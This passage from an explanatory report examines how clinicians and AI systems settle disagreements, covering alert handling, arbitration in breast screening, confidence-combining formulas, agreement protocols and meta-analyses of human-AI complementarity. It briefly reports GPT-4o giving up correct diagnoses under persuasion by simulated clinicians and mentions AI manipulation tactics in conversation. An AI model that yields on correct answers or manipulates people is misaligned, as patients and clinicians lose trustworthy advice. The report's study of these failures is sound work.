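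The choice of model probably explains little. Both studies used GPT-4o, the first in an August 2024 version and the trial in a May 2025 version. A current model would probably catch more of the errors that received a green tick. But it couldn't much improve the red alerts that clinicians disregarded, since more than nine in ten of those reviewed were already sound.

### Disagreeing with the AI for a reason

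A clinician who rejects an alert may still benefit if it makes her think about why. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* with 25 physicians training in intensive care. Each physician talked through four difficult cases of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. They had an AI display for three of the cases but not the fourth. Different displays showed the patient's unusual features, predicted risks, what other doctors had done for similar patients, or a recommended treatment.

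For a patient with low blood pressure and possible liver failure, the AI's predictions favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise the blood pressure. One physician disagreed and, while listing reasons why the patient needed the drugs, arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, a type of kidney failure caused by liver disease. This strengthened the case for giving them. Sivaraman and colleagues call this a "justified rejection" and report that giving such justifications helped physicians solidify their reasoning.

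The study doesn't show whether the physicians reasoned any better, because it didn't score their reasons and many of the decisions had no clearly right answer. Defending a mistake can also make someone surer of it. The study still supports asking clinicians for a short reason when they reject an alert, mainly because they and their colleagues can then check the reason.

Simply mentioning an option also had an effect. In one case, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. One of the six physicians who had no AI considered giving them.

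In another case, the AI listed a history of heart valve disease as an unusual feature, which was a reason to be careful with fluids, but the patient's latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the warning looked into the contradiction, decided that the heart was no longer a concern and felt able to give more fluid. A good prompt should lead people to investigate a question and answer it themselves, as this one did.

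Some cues worked less well. In four instances, physicians dropped their plans after learning that few doctors had done the same for similar patients. One remarked that "pretty much nobody did that". A plan's rarity may be a reason to reconsider it, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong for the patient.

### When a persuasive AI is wrong

In the 1,000-case example with independent errors, the person starts with 800 right answers and could make at most 170 good switches and 120 bad ones, which limits what persuasion can achieve. The table compares three invented prompts that differ only in how often she switches.

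| | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt | 30% | 10% | 839 |
| Persuasive prompt | 90% | 90% | 845 |
| Prompt that helps her tell who is right | 70% | 20% | 895 |

If she is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong, each percentage point increase in her switching rate adds 1.7 good switches and 1.2 bad ones. Her total can't exceed the AI's own score of 850, and she reaches it only if she always switches. If the AI were less accurate than she is, switching more often would make the pair less accurate. Complementarity therefore depends on the gap between the first two columns.

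Explanations often fail to widen this gap, as in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with visual puzzles. *AI Watchdog* describes five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help.

A person may reconsider without the AI giving any argument. Several physicians in the sepsis study were surprised by a recommended treatment, thought of their own justification for it and then followed it. The justification may have been sound, but a doctor who came up with the reasons herself could easily mistake them for independent support.

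Pressure to comply with alerts creates a similar risk. In Penda's 2025 study, the 10% of clinicians best at clearing red alerts reduced the share they left red to zero. But about 4% of the red alerts reviewed in the later trial were unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who clears every alert over hundreds of visits has probably followed some bad advice or reworded her notes until the alert went away. Managers should therefore reward clinicians for handling alerts well, which sometimes means rejecting them.

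The AI can be less one-sided if it gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes this approach, which Miller proposed in 2023 as "evaluative AI". In the tonsillitis case, the software would list the findings for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the clinician to weigh them. This takes longer, so it suits a serious disagreement better than a routine alert.

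The risk may be greater in conversation, where an AI can answer each of the person's objections with another argument. *AI Watchdog*, a paper on manipulative tactics in such conversations, says that cognitive forcing has not yet been evaluated as a defence against them. A hospital could limit the exchange to one objection from the AI and one reply from the doctor. If they still disagreed, someone else could decide, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on which of them argued longer.

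## Settling what stays in dispute

Suppose a radiologist and an AI have each given their reasons, she has looked at the mammogram again, and they still disagree about whether the patient needs further tests. One of them can make the final decision, a formula can combine their confidence, a third judge can decide, or they can keep exchanging estimates until they agree. In the 1,000-case example with independent errors, always following the AI settles 170 of the 290 disagreements correctly. Another rule is worth the extra trouble only if it settles more of them correctly or has some advantage besides accuracy. For simplicity, the examples below assume that reassessment has not changed any answers.

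### Letting one party decide

In most of the systems described so far, the person makes the final decision. This requires nothing extra, and it makes sense if she has evidence that the AI lacks. But she has already considered the AI's answer and rejected it, so the pair gets every disputed case wrong when the AI was right. In the example, the pair would get 800 cases right, the same as the person alone. Letting the AI decide would raise the total to 850, but then nobody would need the person's answer.

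Letting whichever of the two has the better record on that kind of case make the final decision is usually better. In the earlier example, where the AI did better on routine cases and the person on unusual ones, this rule got 87.5% right. It requires separate records for each kind of case, and someone must be able to tell which kind a new case is before knowing the answer.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people working out such a rule for themselves. Nine teams of experienced quiz players, 23 people in all, played 24 games with AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, whoever buzzed first, human or AI, answered for the whole team. A team that answered wrongly was shut out of the question and could lose points, so teams were allowed to mute an AI for the rest of the game.

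The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. They achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, when the AI might already have lost points. Quiz players also hear the right answer within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait years to find out whether a woman she sent home had cancer. A hospital therefore can't rely on its staff to learn from experience whether to trust the person or the AI.

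If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a joint decision can follow the more cautious answer, whether it comes from the person or the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested an AI in place of the second radiologist on past examinations of 45,602 women. If the service had recalled every woman whom either the first radiologist or the AI found suspicious, it would have recalled 65.4% of the women who had cancer then or were diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 49.2% when further readers reviewed the suspicions. But it would also have recalled 11.8% of the healthy women instead of 3.2%, or about 33 more healthy women for each extra woman with cancer. Some of the extra recalls of women with cancer might still not have found it, because the AI had often marked the wrong place.

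### Combining the two by confidence

If the person and the AI both state how sure they are, a formula can weigh their confidence using odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Suppose one of two diagnoses must be right, and the person is 70% sure of A while the AI is 90% sure of B.

1. The person gives B a 30% chance, so her odds on B are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.
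2. The AI's odds on B are 0.90/0.10, or 9.
3. Multiplying them gives 3.86, and 3.86/4.86 is a 79% chance of B.

This is correct under three conditions. Both must be calibrated, meaning that answers they are 70% sure of are right 70% of the time. Their evidence must be independent for any given diagnosis. A and B must also have been equally likely before anyone looked at the case. The table shows how the 79% changes if one of these conditions fails.

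| What is different | True chance of B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% |
| The AI is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90% | 50% |
| Both estimates include the same clue, which favours B by 3 to 1 | 56% |
| Only one in ten such patients has B | 97% |

If the AI is overconfident, the two opinions cancel out exactly, because each justifies 70% confidence on its own. If both opinions rely on the same clue, such as the patient's age, multiplying the odds counts that clue twice. The clue favours B by 3 to 1, so the combined odds for B have to be divided by three. If it favoured B by 4 to 1, A would be slightly more likely than B.

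The last row may look strange, since the person thinks B is unlikely. But if only one in ten such patients has B, a doctor who puts the chance at 30% must have seen something that points towards it. Her estimate and the AI's both already include the low starting odds, so the formula has to divide by them once:

odds on B = person's odds × AI's odds / starting odds.

When the starting odds are even, the rule picks the answer of whichever party is more confident. An AI that claimed 95% confidence in every answer would therefore win nearly every dispute. The more confident answer can be wrong. When the quiz players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Teams seldom chose by the confidence scores, and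 when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

A hospital can partly correct for this by replacing each party's stated confidence with its past accuracy at that confidence level. If a party's "90%" answers have been right 70% of the time, the hospital counts them as 70%. Correcting for shared evidence takes a more elaborate model, such as the Bayesian one Steyvers and colleagues published in 2022. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write that this model needs complex weighting and a lot of training data, and they recommend asking another person instead.

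### Asking a third judge

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Sending a disagreement to another judge is called arbitration. The hybrid confirmation tree did better than AI advice in the same group's earlier study of ten datasets.

Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. With independent errors, the final answer is right if all goes well at the start, or if one of the two is wrong and the second person picks the right side:

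accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

If p is 0.80 and a is 0.85, this comes to 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136, or 91.2%. In the 1,000-case example, the second person settles 232 of the 290 disagreements correctly, which raises the number of correct decisions to 912. A majority vote of three people would reach 89.6%, and even if the third person voted only to break ties, it would take an average of 2.32 people per case, compared with 1.29 for the tree.

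The AI's answer loses under this rule only if two people separately reject it. When two people who are each right 80% of the time agree, their combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, while the AI's odds are 5.7 to 1. The two people are therefore more likely to be right than the AI unless its accuracy reaches 94%, which is also odds of 16 to 1. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 97% of the time, adding the third judge would lower accuracy to 95%.

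Berger and colleagues applied the method to existing judgements in six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. It was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. But in all six datasets it was less accurate than the AI alone, so it never achieved complementarity. In five of the datasets, two people's answers were more alike than a person's and the AI's. People tended to make the same mistakes, and when two people share a mistake, they overrule the AI.

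Disputed cases are also harder than average, so a third judge who is right on 80% of all cases will be right on fewer of the disputed ones. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 cases are easy, and everyone gets them right. On the 500 hard ones, each person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, with independent errors. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but every dispute now concerns a hard case, where the third judge is right only 60% of the time.

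| | All cases equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 710 |
| Disagreements | 290 | 230 |
| Third judge right on these | 80% | 60% |
| Total right | 912 | 848 |

The gain from the third judge has disappeared, and the result is two cases worse than the AI alone. Real cases probably fall between the two columns. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) examined 128 cancers that an English screening service had found after two human readers disagreed. Of these, 61% measured 15 mm or less, compared with 48% of the cancers on which the readers had agreed. A hospital should therefore judge its arbitrators by their record on past disputes.

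### Eleven extra cancers in Scotland

In the GEMINI study at the screening service in Aberdeen, arbitrators had the narrower task of reviewing women whom only the AI recommended recalling (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled any disagreement between them. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again, with the regions the AI had flagged as suspicious marked on the images.

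| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Included in the study | 10,889 |
| Only the AI recommended recall | 1,345 |
| Senior readers recalled | 55 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 11 |

Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%. One in five of the extra recalls found cancer, about the same rate as for routine recalls. The review took 30 seconds or less in 63% of cases. Ng and colleagues studied a similar service, where extra review found 24 more cancers but also led to 70 more recalls.

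Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, which decided not to recall them. Another review can therefore change the outcome even after a third person has decided. But the study had no comparison group in which senior readers reviewed the images without the AI's marks, so some of the benefit may have come just from having experienced people look again.

The readers dismissed 96% of the cases the AI flagged as suspicious. In just over half of the dismissed cases, they saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram that the AI had not taken into account. The three-year follow-up is not yet complete, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women the readers did not recall had cancer. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer, but the health service and university team did the analysis in a workspace the company could not access.

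### Arbitrators who dismiss correct findings

The English study does have long follow-up, and it shows that arbitrators can discard much of what an AI contributes. Pairs drawn from 22 readers settled 8,732 cases. The table gives the share of women with cancer who would have been recalled under each arrangement.

| When the cancer came to light | Two readers: before | Two readers: after arbitration | Reader and AI: before | Reader and AI: after arbitration |
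|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the reader and the AI together picked out more than twice as many of the later cancers as two readers did. Most of that advantage was gone after arbitration. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also rightly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged for recall, so they were wrong only about 4% of the times they overruled it. The task was difficult because cancers were rare and the AI was usually wrong in these cases.

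The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so dismissing its warning was understandable. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. The remaining 24 had both correct and misleading marks, or a second cancer that the AI had missed. About three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, compared with roughly half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. If the readers saw no change since the last mammogram, and knew the AI had not looked at that mammogram, they had a reason to trust their own judgement.

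The arbitrators could see which opinion came from the AI, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey only "somewhat trusted" it. A hospital could ask the arbitrator to give her own opinion before seeing the other two, then show her both without saying whose they were. She could still use the AI's marks, but she would find it harder to side with a colleague out of habit.

Arbitration also takes time. Replacing the second reader with AI reduced ordinary readings by 46%, after allowing for examinations the AI couldn't process, but increased arbitrations by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar increase of 60%. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* explains that arbitrations rise even if the AI recalls as many women as a human reader would, because it misses some cancers that people find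 and finds some that they miss. A partner that makes different errors is valuable for that reason, but it also produces more disputes to settle.

A third judge can't correct a mistake that the person and the AI both make, because there is no dispute to settle. In *Diagnostic accuracy*, pairing one reader with the AI raised detection overall, but the pair missed 40 cancers that two readers had found, 35 of them high-risk.

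### When a second AI takes sides

A second AI would be a cheaper third judge than a second person. The quiz study tested a similar setup in another part of the game, where the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. At least one of the two AIs was right 77.6% of the time, so the teams did better than someone who always picked the better AI answer, partly by reaching some right answers that nobody had proposed at first.

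Teams were more likely to adopt an AI's answer when the AIs agreed. They switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time when both gave the same right answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed. Agreement also misled teams when both AIs made the same mistake. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of all cases where they could have, but in more than 10% of those where both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

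When one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the figure covers only disputes in which the majority was wrong. A team that always sided with the majority would have failed in all of these cases, even though that might still be the best policy overall.

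Whether two votes should outweigh one depends on whether the voters make independent errors. Several of the 16 AIs used the same underlying models, such as the older GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two AIs built on the same model may agree because they share a flaw. The teams learned to choose between conflicting AIs, and picked the right one 75.0% of the time by the end, up from 27.1%. A hospital that uses a second AI to settle disputes should choose one with different training or evidence, and check how often the two are wrong together.

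### Exchanging and revising estimates

A dispute can also end because the two parties learn from each other. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under ideal conditions, they must end up agreeing. As Aaronson states the theorem in *The Complexity of Agreement*, if honest, rational agents start from the same prior beliefs, and their current opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. When an AI says 90%, the doctor learns something about what it has found, and if she still says 30%, the AI learns something about what she has seen.

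A doctor and an AI don't start from the same beliefs, and neither reasons perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of shared beliefs and perfect reasoning with a weaker one, that each speaker is calibrated given what the other has just said. The AI states a probability, the doctor agrees or states her own, the AI revises, and they continue until their estimates are close enough. Calibration requires, for example, that when the AI says 30% and the doctor answers 50%, the event happens in half of those cases.

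This condition explains why the exchange comes to an end:

1. If the event happens half the time, the AI's estimate of 30% has an average squared error of 0.29, while her 50% has an error of 0.25.
2. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the two estimates, and the same is true for any gap. Every calibrated reply that differs by at least ε therefore reduces the squared error by at least ε².
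3. If they still disagree on at least a share δ of the cases, the average error over all cases falls by at least δε² per turn.
4. The average error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

The final estimates are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones, so the theorem guarantees complementarity. But its limit on the number of turns is very loose. It allows up to 1,000 turns to bring the two estimates within ten percentage points of each other on 90% of cases. If the parties state only which action they prefer, and stop once each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own, the corresponding limit is 100. These are worst cases, and an actual exchange could be much shorter.

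Software can meet the calibration condition by adjusting its estimates as results come in, but a person may not meet it. She may give in because she is tired, or stick to her answer out of pride. A language model may also give in, as GPT-4o did when simulated clinicians persuaded it to abandon correct diagnoses. The theorem's guarantee of greater accuracy doesn't apply to agreement reached by giving in like this.

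Even perfect reasoners can agree without having pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like a lamp with two switches. The lamp is lit if exactly one switch is on, and each switch is on half the time. Alice can see one switch and Bob the other. Both say the lamp has a 50% chance of being lit, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the lamp was lit.

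Exchanging estimates does pool the parties' information if their clues are useful separately. The exact condition is that whenever the combined evidence would predict better than a constant guess, at least one party's evidence must do so alone. Most medical clues are somewhat useful on their own, so cases as extreme as the lamp are probably uncommon. But a doctor and an AI that can show each other their evidence should do that first. Exchanging estimates is more useful when evidence is hard to share, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

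### Discussing a decision point by point

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an exchange of reasons between an AI and people who had themselves been admitted to graduate school. The participants judged whether applicants would receive an offer from a US university. For each part of an application, the participant and the AI each estimated how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. If a participant estimated that an applicant's grades lowered the chance by 5 points and the AI estimated that they raised it by 13, the system pointed out the difference and invited the participant to discuss it.

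The AI's estimates came from a statistical model trained on simulated applications, while GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, conducted the conversation. GPT-3.5 also scored the participant's arguments for qualities such as relevance, logic and evidence, and the AI could revise its estimate in response. Participants could revise their own estimates at any time.

The experiment used borderline applicants on whom both people and the model were right only about half the time. People made better decisions, and were better at knowing when to rely on the AI, after discussing the applicants with it than when they had a conventional AI that only explained its recommendation. This supports discussion for cases that both sides find hard, but it doesn't support it for cases where one side is clearly stronger. The applicants were also fictitious, with profiles generated from published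 statistics.

Letting the AI revise its view makes the exchange fairer, but an AI that rewards good arguments may give up a right answer in response to a clear, logical argument that rests on a false claim. The system should keep both original answers so that a later reviewer can see who changed their mind and why.

### Who is answerable

An AI can't be held to account, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the result under every rule for settling a dispute. Legal liability varies by country, but practical responsibilities depend on who had the power to change the decision.

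| Rule | Who should answer for the decision | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides | That person | Time, and the evidence for the AI's answer |
| The AI decides on some kinds of case | Whoever approved the rule | Records showing that the AI is more reliable on those cases |
| A formula combines their confidence | Whoever approved the formula | Regular checks of calibration and shared errors |
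| A third judge decides | The third judge | Both sides' reasons, and the authority to overrule a colleague |
| They exchange estimates until they agree | The person who signs the final answer | A record of the first answers and every change |

Mirsky and colleagues point out that referring a case to a person achieves little if that person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it. A radiologist with 30 seconds for each dispute may sign the decision without much control over it. They also warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. If the dispute is about how much risk a patient should accept, neither a formula nor a vote should settle it without the patient.

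Under the third-judge rule, at least one person has always approved the final answer, which Berger and colleagues present as a guarantee of accountability. But in the 71% of cases where the first person and the AI agree, only that person has approved it. A third judge who sides with the AI takes responsibility for an answer that her colleague rejected, so she should record her reasons. Patients may also want to know how the decision was made. In Aberdeen, a clinician met each woman recalled after the extra review and explained that the AI had found an area that needed a closer look.

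## Measuring whether joint decisions improved

Whether joint decisions have improved depends on what they are compared with. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports that physicians averaged 28.97 points on five cases when they worked alone and 33.62 with AI. The paper calls this a 116.1% improvement, although the scores work out to 16%. But the AI averaged 33.80 on its own, so the physicians seem to have added nothing to its performance, even though they scored higher with it than without it.

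### Three baselines

A test of joint decisions needs to compare the pair with the person alone, the AI alone, and the person after a second look without AI, all on the same cases. The pair is complementary only if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Comparing the pair with the person's second look separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of reconsidering the case. The trial with physicians by Everett and colleagues could not separate these effects.

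Suppose that in the 1,000-case example with independent errors, the person rechecks her answers without AI, correcting 40 of her 200 wrong answers and changing 10 of her 800 right ones to wrong ones. Suppose also that with the AI's advice, she makes 70% of the possible good switches and 20% of the possible bad ones, as with the best of the three prompts compared earlier.

| Arrangement | Right answers |
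|---|---|
| Person alone | 800 |
| Person after a second look without AI | 830 |
| AI alone | 850 |
| Person with AI | 895 |

The pair gets 95 more answers right than the person alone, but she would have gained 30 of those without the AI, so the advice added 65. A hospital that credited the advice with all 95 would overstate its value by nearly half.

On a yes/no question, asking her to take a second look at only the disputed cases would give away the AI's answer, so the hospital should mix in cases on which she and the AI agree. Her first answers can provide the person-alone baseline if she records them before seeing the AI's, but she may try less hard when she knows she will get help. A separate group that never sees the AI's answers would show whether this happens. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination,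 because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

The hospital also needs a large enough sample to distinguish the pair's lead of 4.5 percentage points over the AI from chance. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 7 points. With 200 cases, it would run from about −1 to 10, so the hospital could not tell whether the pair was better. Differences between users would widen both intervals.

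*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a more demanding comparison, with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information in both answers. This benchmark is fairer than the ceiling of 970. If the decision-maker saw only the two answers in the example, she would do best to follow the AI every time, which would get 850 right. If she could also tell the routine cases from the unusual ones described earlier, she would get 875. A pair that gets 895 must have used further information, perhaps from the cases themselves.

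### Counting the switches

To show how the pair reached the total of 895, the hospital has to record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for every case.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 680 | Both right from the start |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 96 | She kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 24 | Bad switch |
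| Wrong | Right | Right | 119 | Good switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 51 | She kept a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Shared error |

A real table should have two more rows, for cases in which she changes an answer that the AI agreed with.

The good switch rate is the number of good switches divided by the number of cases in which she was wrong and the AI was right, here 119/170, or 70%. The bad switch rate is the number of bad switches divided by the number of cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, here 24/120, or 20%. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two closely related measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

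- relative AI reliance = good switches / (good switches + wrong answers kept against right advice)
- relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / (right answers kept + bad switches)

The first is the good switch rate, and the second is 1 minus the bad switch rate. In the example they are 0.70 and 0.80. Ideally both would equal 1, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't clearly show that she relied on the AI.

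Together they determine whether the pair achieves complementarity. In the example, the pair beats the AI if

170 × relative AI reliance + 120 × relative self-reliance > 170.

She has to accept about 44% of the AI's corrections if she keeps 80% of her right answers when it is wrong, and 79% if she keeps 30%.

Simpler measures can miss these differences. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Here it is 143/290, or 49%. Someone who switched in a random 49% of disagreements would have the same switch fraction but get about 825 cases right, 70 fewer.

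The counts also give every error the same weight. If each bad switch did five times as much harm as each good switch prevented, the 24 bad switches would cancel out the 119 good ones. A hospital should therefore weight the switches by the same estimates of harm it used to decide which disagreements to flag.

### Following the AI more and deciding worse

In many workplaces the person sees the AI's answer at once, so there is no record of what they would have answered alone. The employer can still count how often the person follows the AI, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish this from how well the person chooses when to follow it. On a yes/no question, the final decision is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice.

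Suppose an AI is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital adds a new explanation display.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 800 | 810 |
| Followed wrong advice | 60 | 110 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 90 | 40 |
| Overrode right advice | 50 | 40 |
| Followed the AI | 86% | 92% |
| Right decisions | 89% | 85% |

She follows the AI on 60 more cases. Its advice is right on 10 of them and wrong on 50, so she makes 40 fewer correct decisions. The pair used to score four points higher than the AI and now scores the same. A hospital that judged the display by how often people followed the AI would call it an improvement.

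Schoeffer and colleagues found a small change of this kind in data from one of their own experiments. Explanations that highlighted task-relevant features raised the share of AI advice that people followed from 59.6% to 61.0%, while people's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.9%. The AI was right 57.1% of the time, so people did better than the AI without the explanations and slightly worse with them. The differences are too small to say much about explanations in general.

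The opposite mistake is to take higher accuracy as proof of better judgement. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, and follow a share A of it at random, their expected accuracy is

(1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A,

where a is the AI's accuracy. With an 85% AI, accuracy rises from 50% when they follow half the advice to 78% when they follow 90%. They reach 85% only by following all of it. Their accuracy improves a great deal, but an AI working alone would still do at least as well.

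A person who overrides an AI at random can beat it by luck in a small test. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. A person who overrides three of the ten at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and AI systems achieve complementarity. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

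The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
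|---|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

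On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. When one research team tested people on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In the same team's bird classification task, the pair did better than either alone, with people right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern may also arise partly because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and people often keep their own answers. If the person is more accurate than the AI, complementarity only requires that switching to the AI's answers corrects at least one more answer than it spoils, but if the AI is more accurate, the net gain from switching must exceed the AI's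 lead.

Results also varied widely around the average. Of the 315 that measured accuracy in decisions, 140, or 44%, were positive, so a hospital can't conclude from the average of −0.23 that its own system will fail. The researchers found signs that journals had favoured positive results in the comparison with the person alone, so the +0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs in the comparison with the better of the person and the AI.

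These results are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the systems were simple statistical models or image classifiers, and researchers simulated the AI in 65 of the results. The average effect of working together, compared with the better of the person and the AI alone, rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, although the 2023 figure was not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, though not rapid progress.

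The analysis also can't test most of the methods described in this report. The researchers recorded features such as the type of task and whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference. They did not record how far the person's strategy or errors differed from the AI's, whether the person answered first, which disagreements the system raised, or who settled them. An average over these experiments is therefore weak evidence about a system that handles disagreements carefully.

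The closest evidence comes from three experiments in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task. In one, physical therapists reviewed the AI's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI used that feedback to reassess the patient. Therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together 93%. But the average effect over the three experiments was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the experiments don't establish that dividing the work is better.

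### Newer results with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026 preprint), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The person and AI together again did better than the person alone (g = +0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

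The second estimate is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because fewer than one result in ten included a measurement of the AI working alone. It fell to −0.20 when the researchers excluded eight unusual experiments. The 2024 and 2026 intervals overlap heavily, so there is no good evidence that pairs have become worse. There is also no sign that stronger models have solved the problem. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so we can probably learn little from it about the most recent models.

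Pairs did better against both baselines when the person and the AI divided the work. But the researchers did not correct for the number of features they examined, and studies in which pairs divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check further samples. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in 30 papers. As the researchers acknowledge, models from different companies can make similar errors, so its agreement doesn't prove that the data are accurate.

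Medical reviews often omit the AI-alone baseline. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies of clinicians with and without AI. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers instead of 66% and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer instead of 82%. The review describes the overall improvement as not statistically significant. Even a significant improvement would not show whether clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

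### Whether people had a chance to learn

A short experiment may underestimate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

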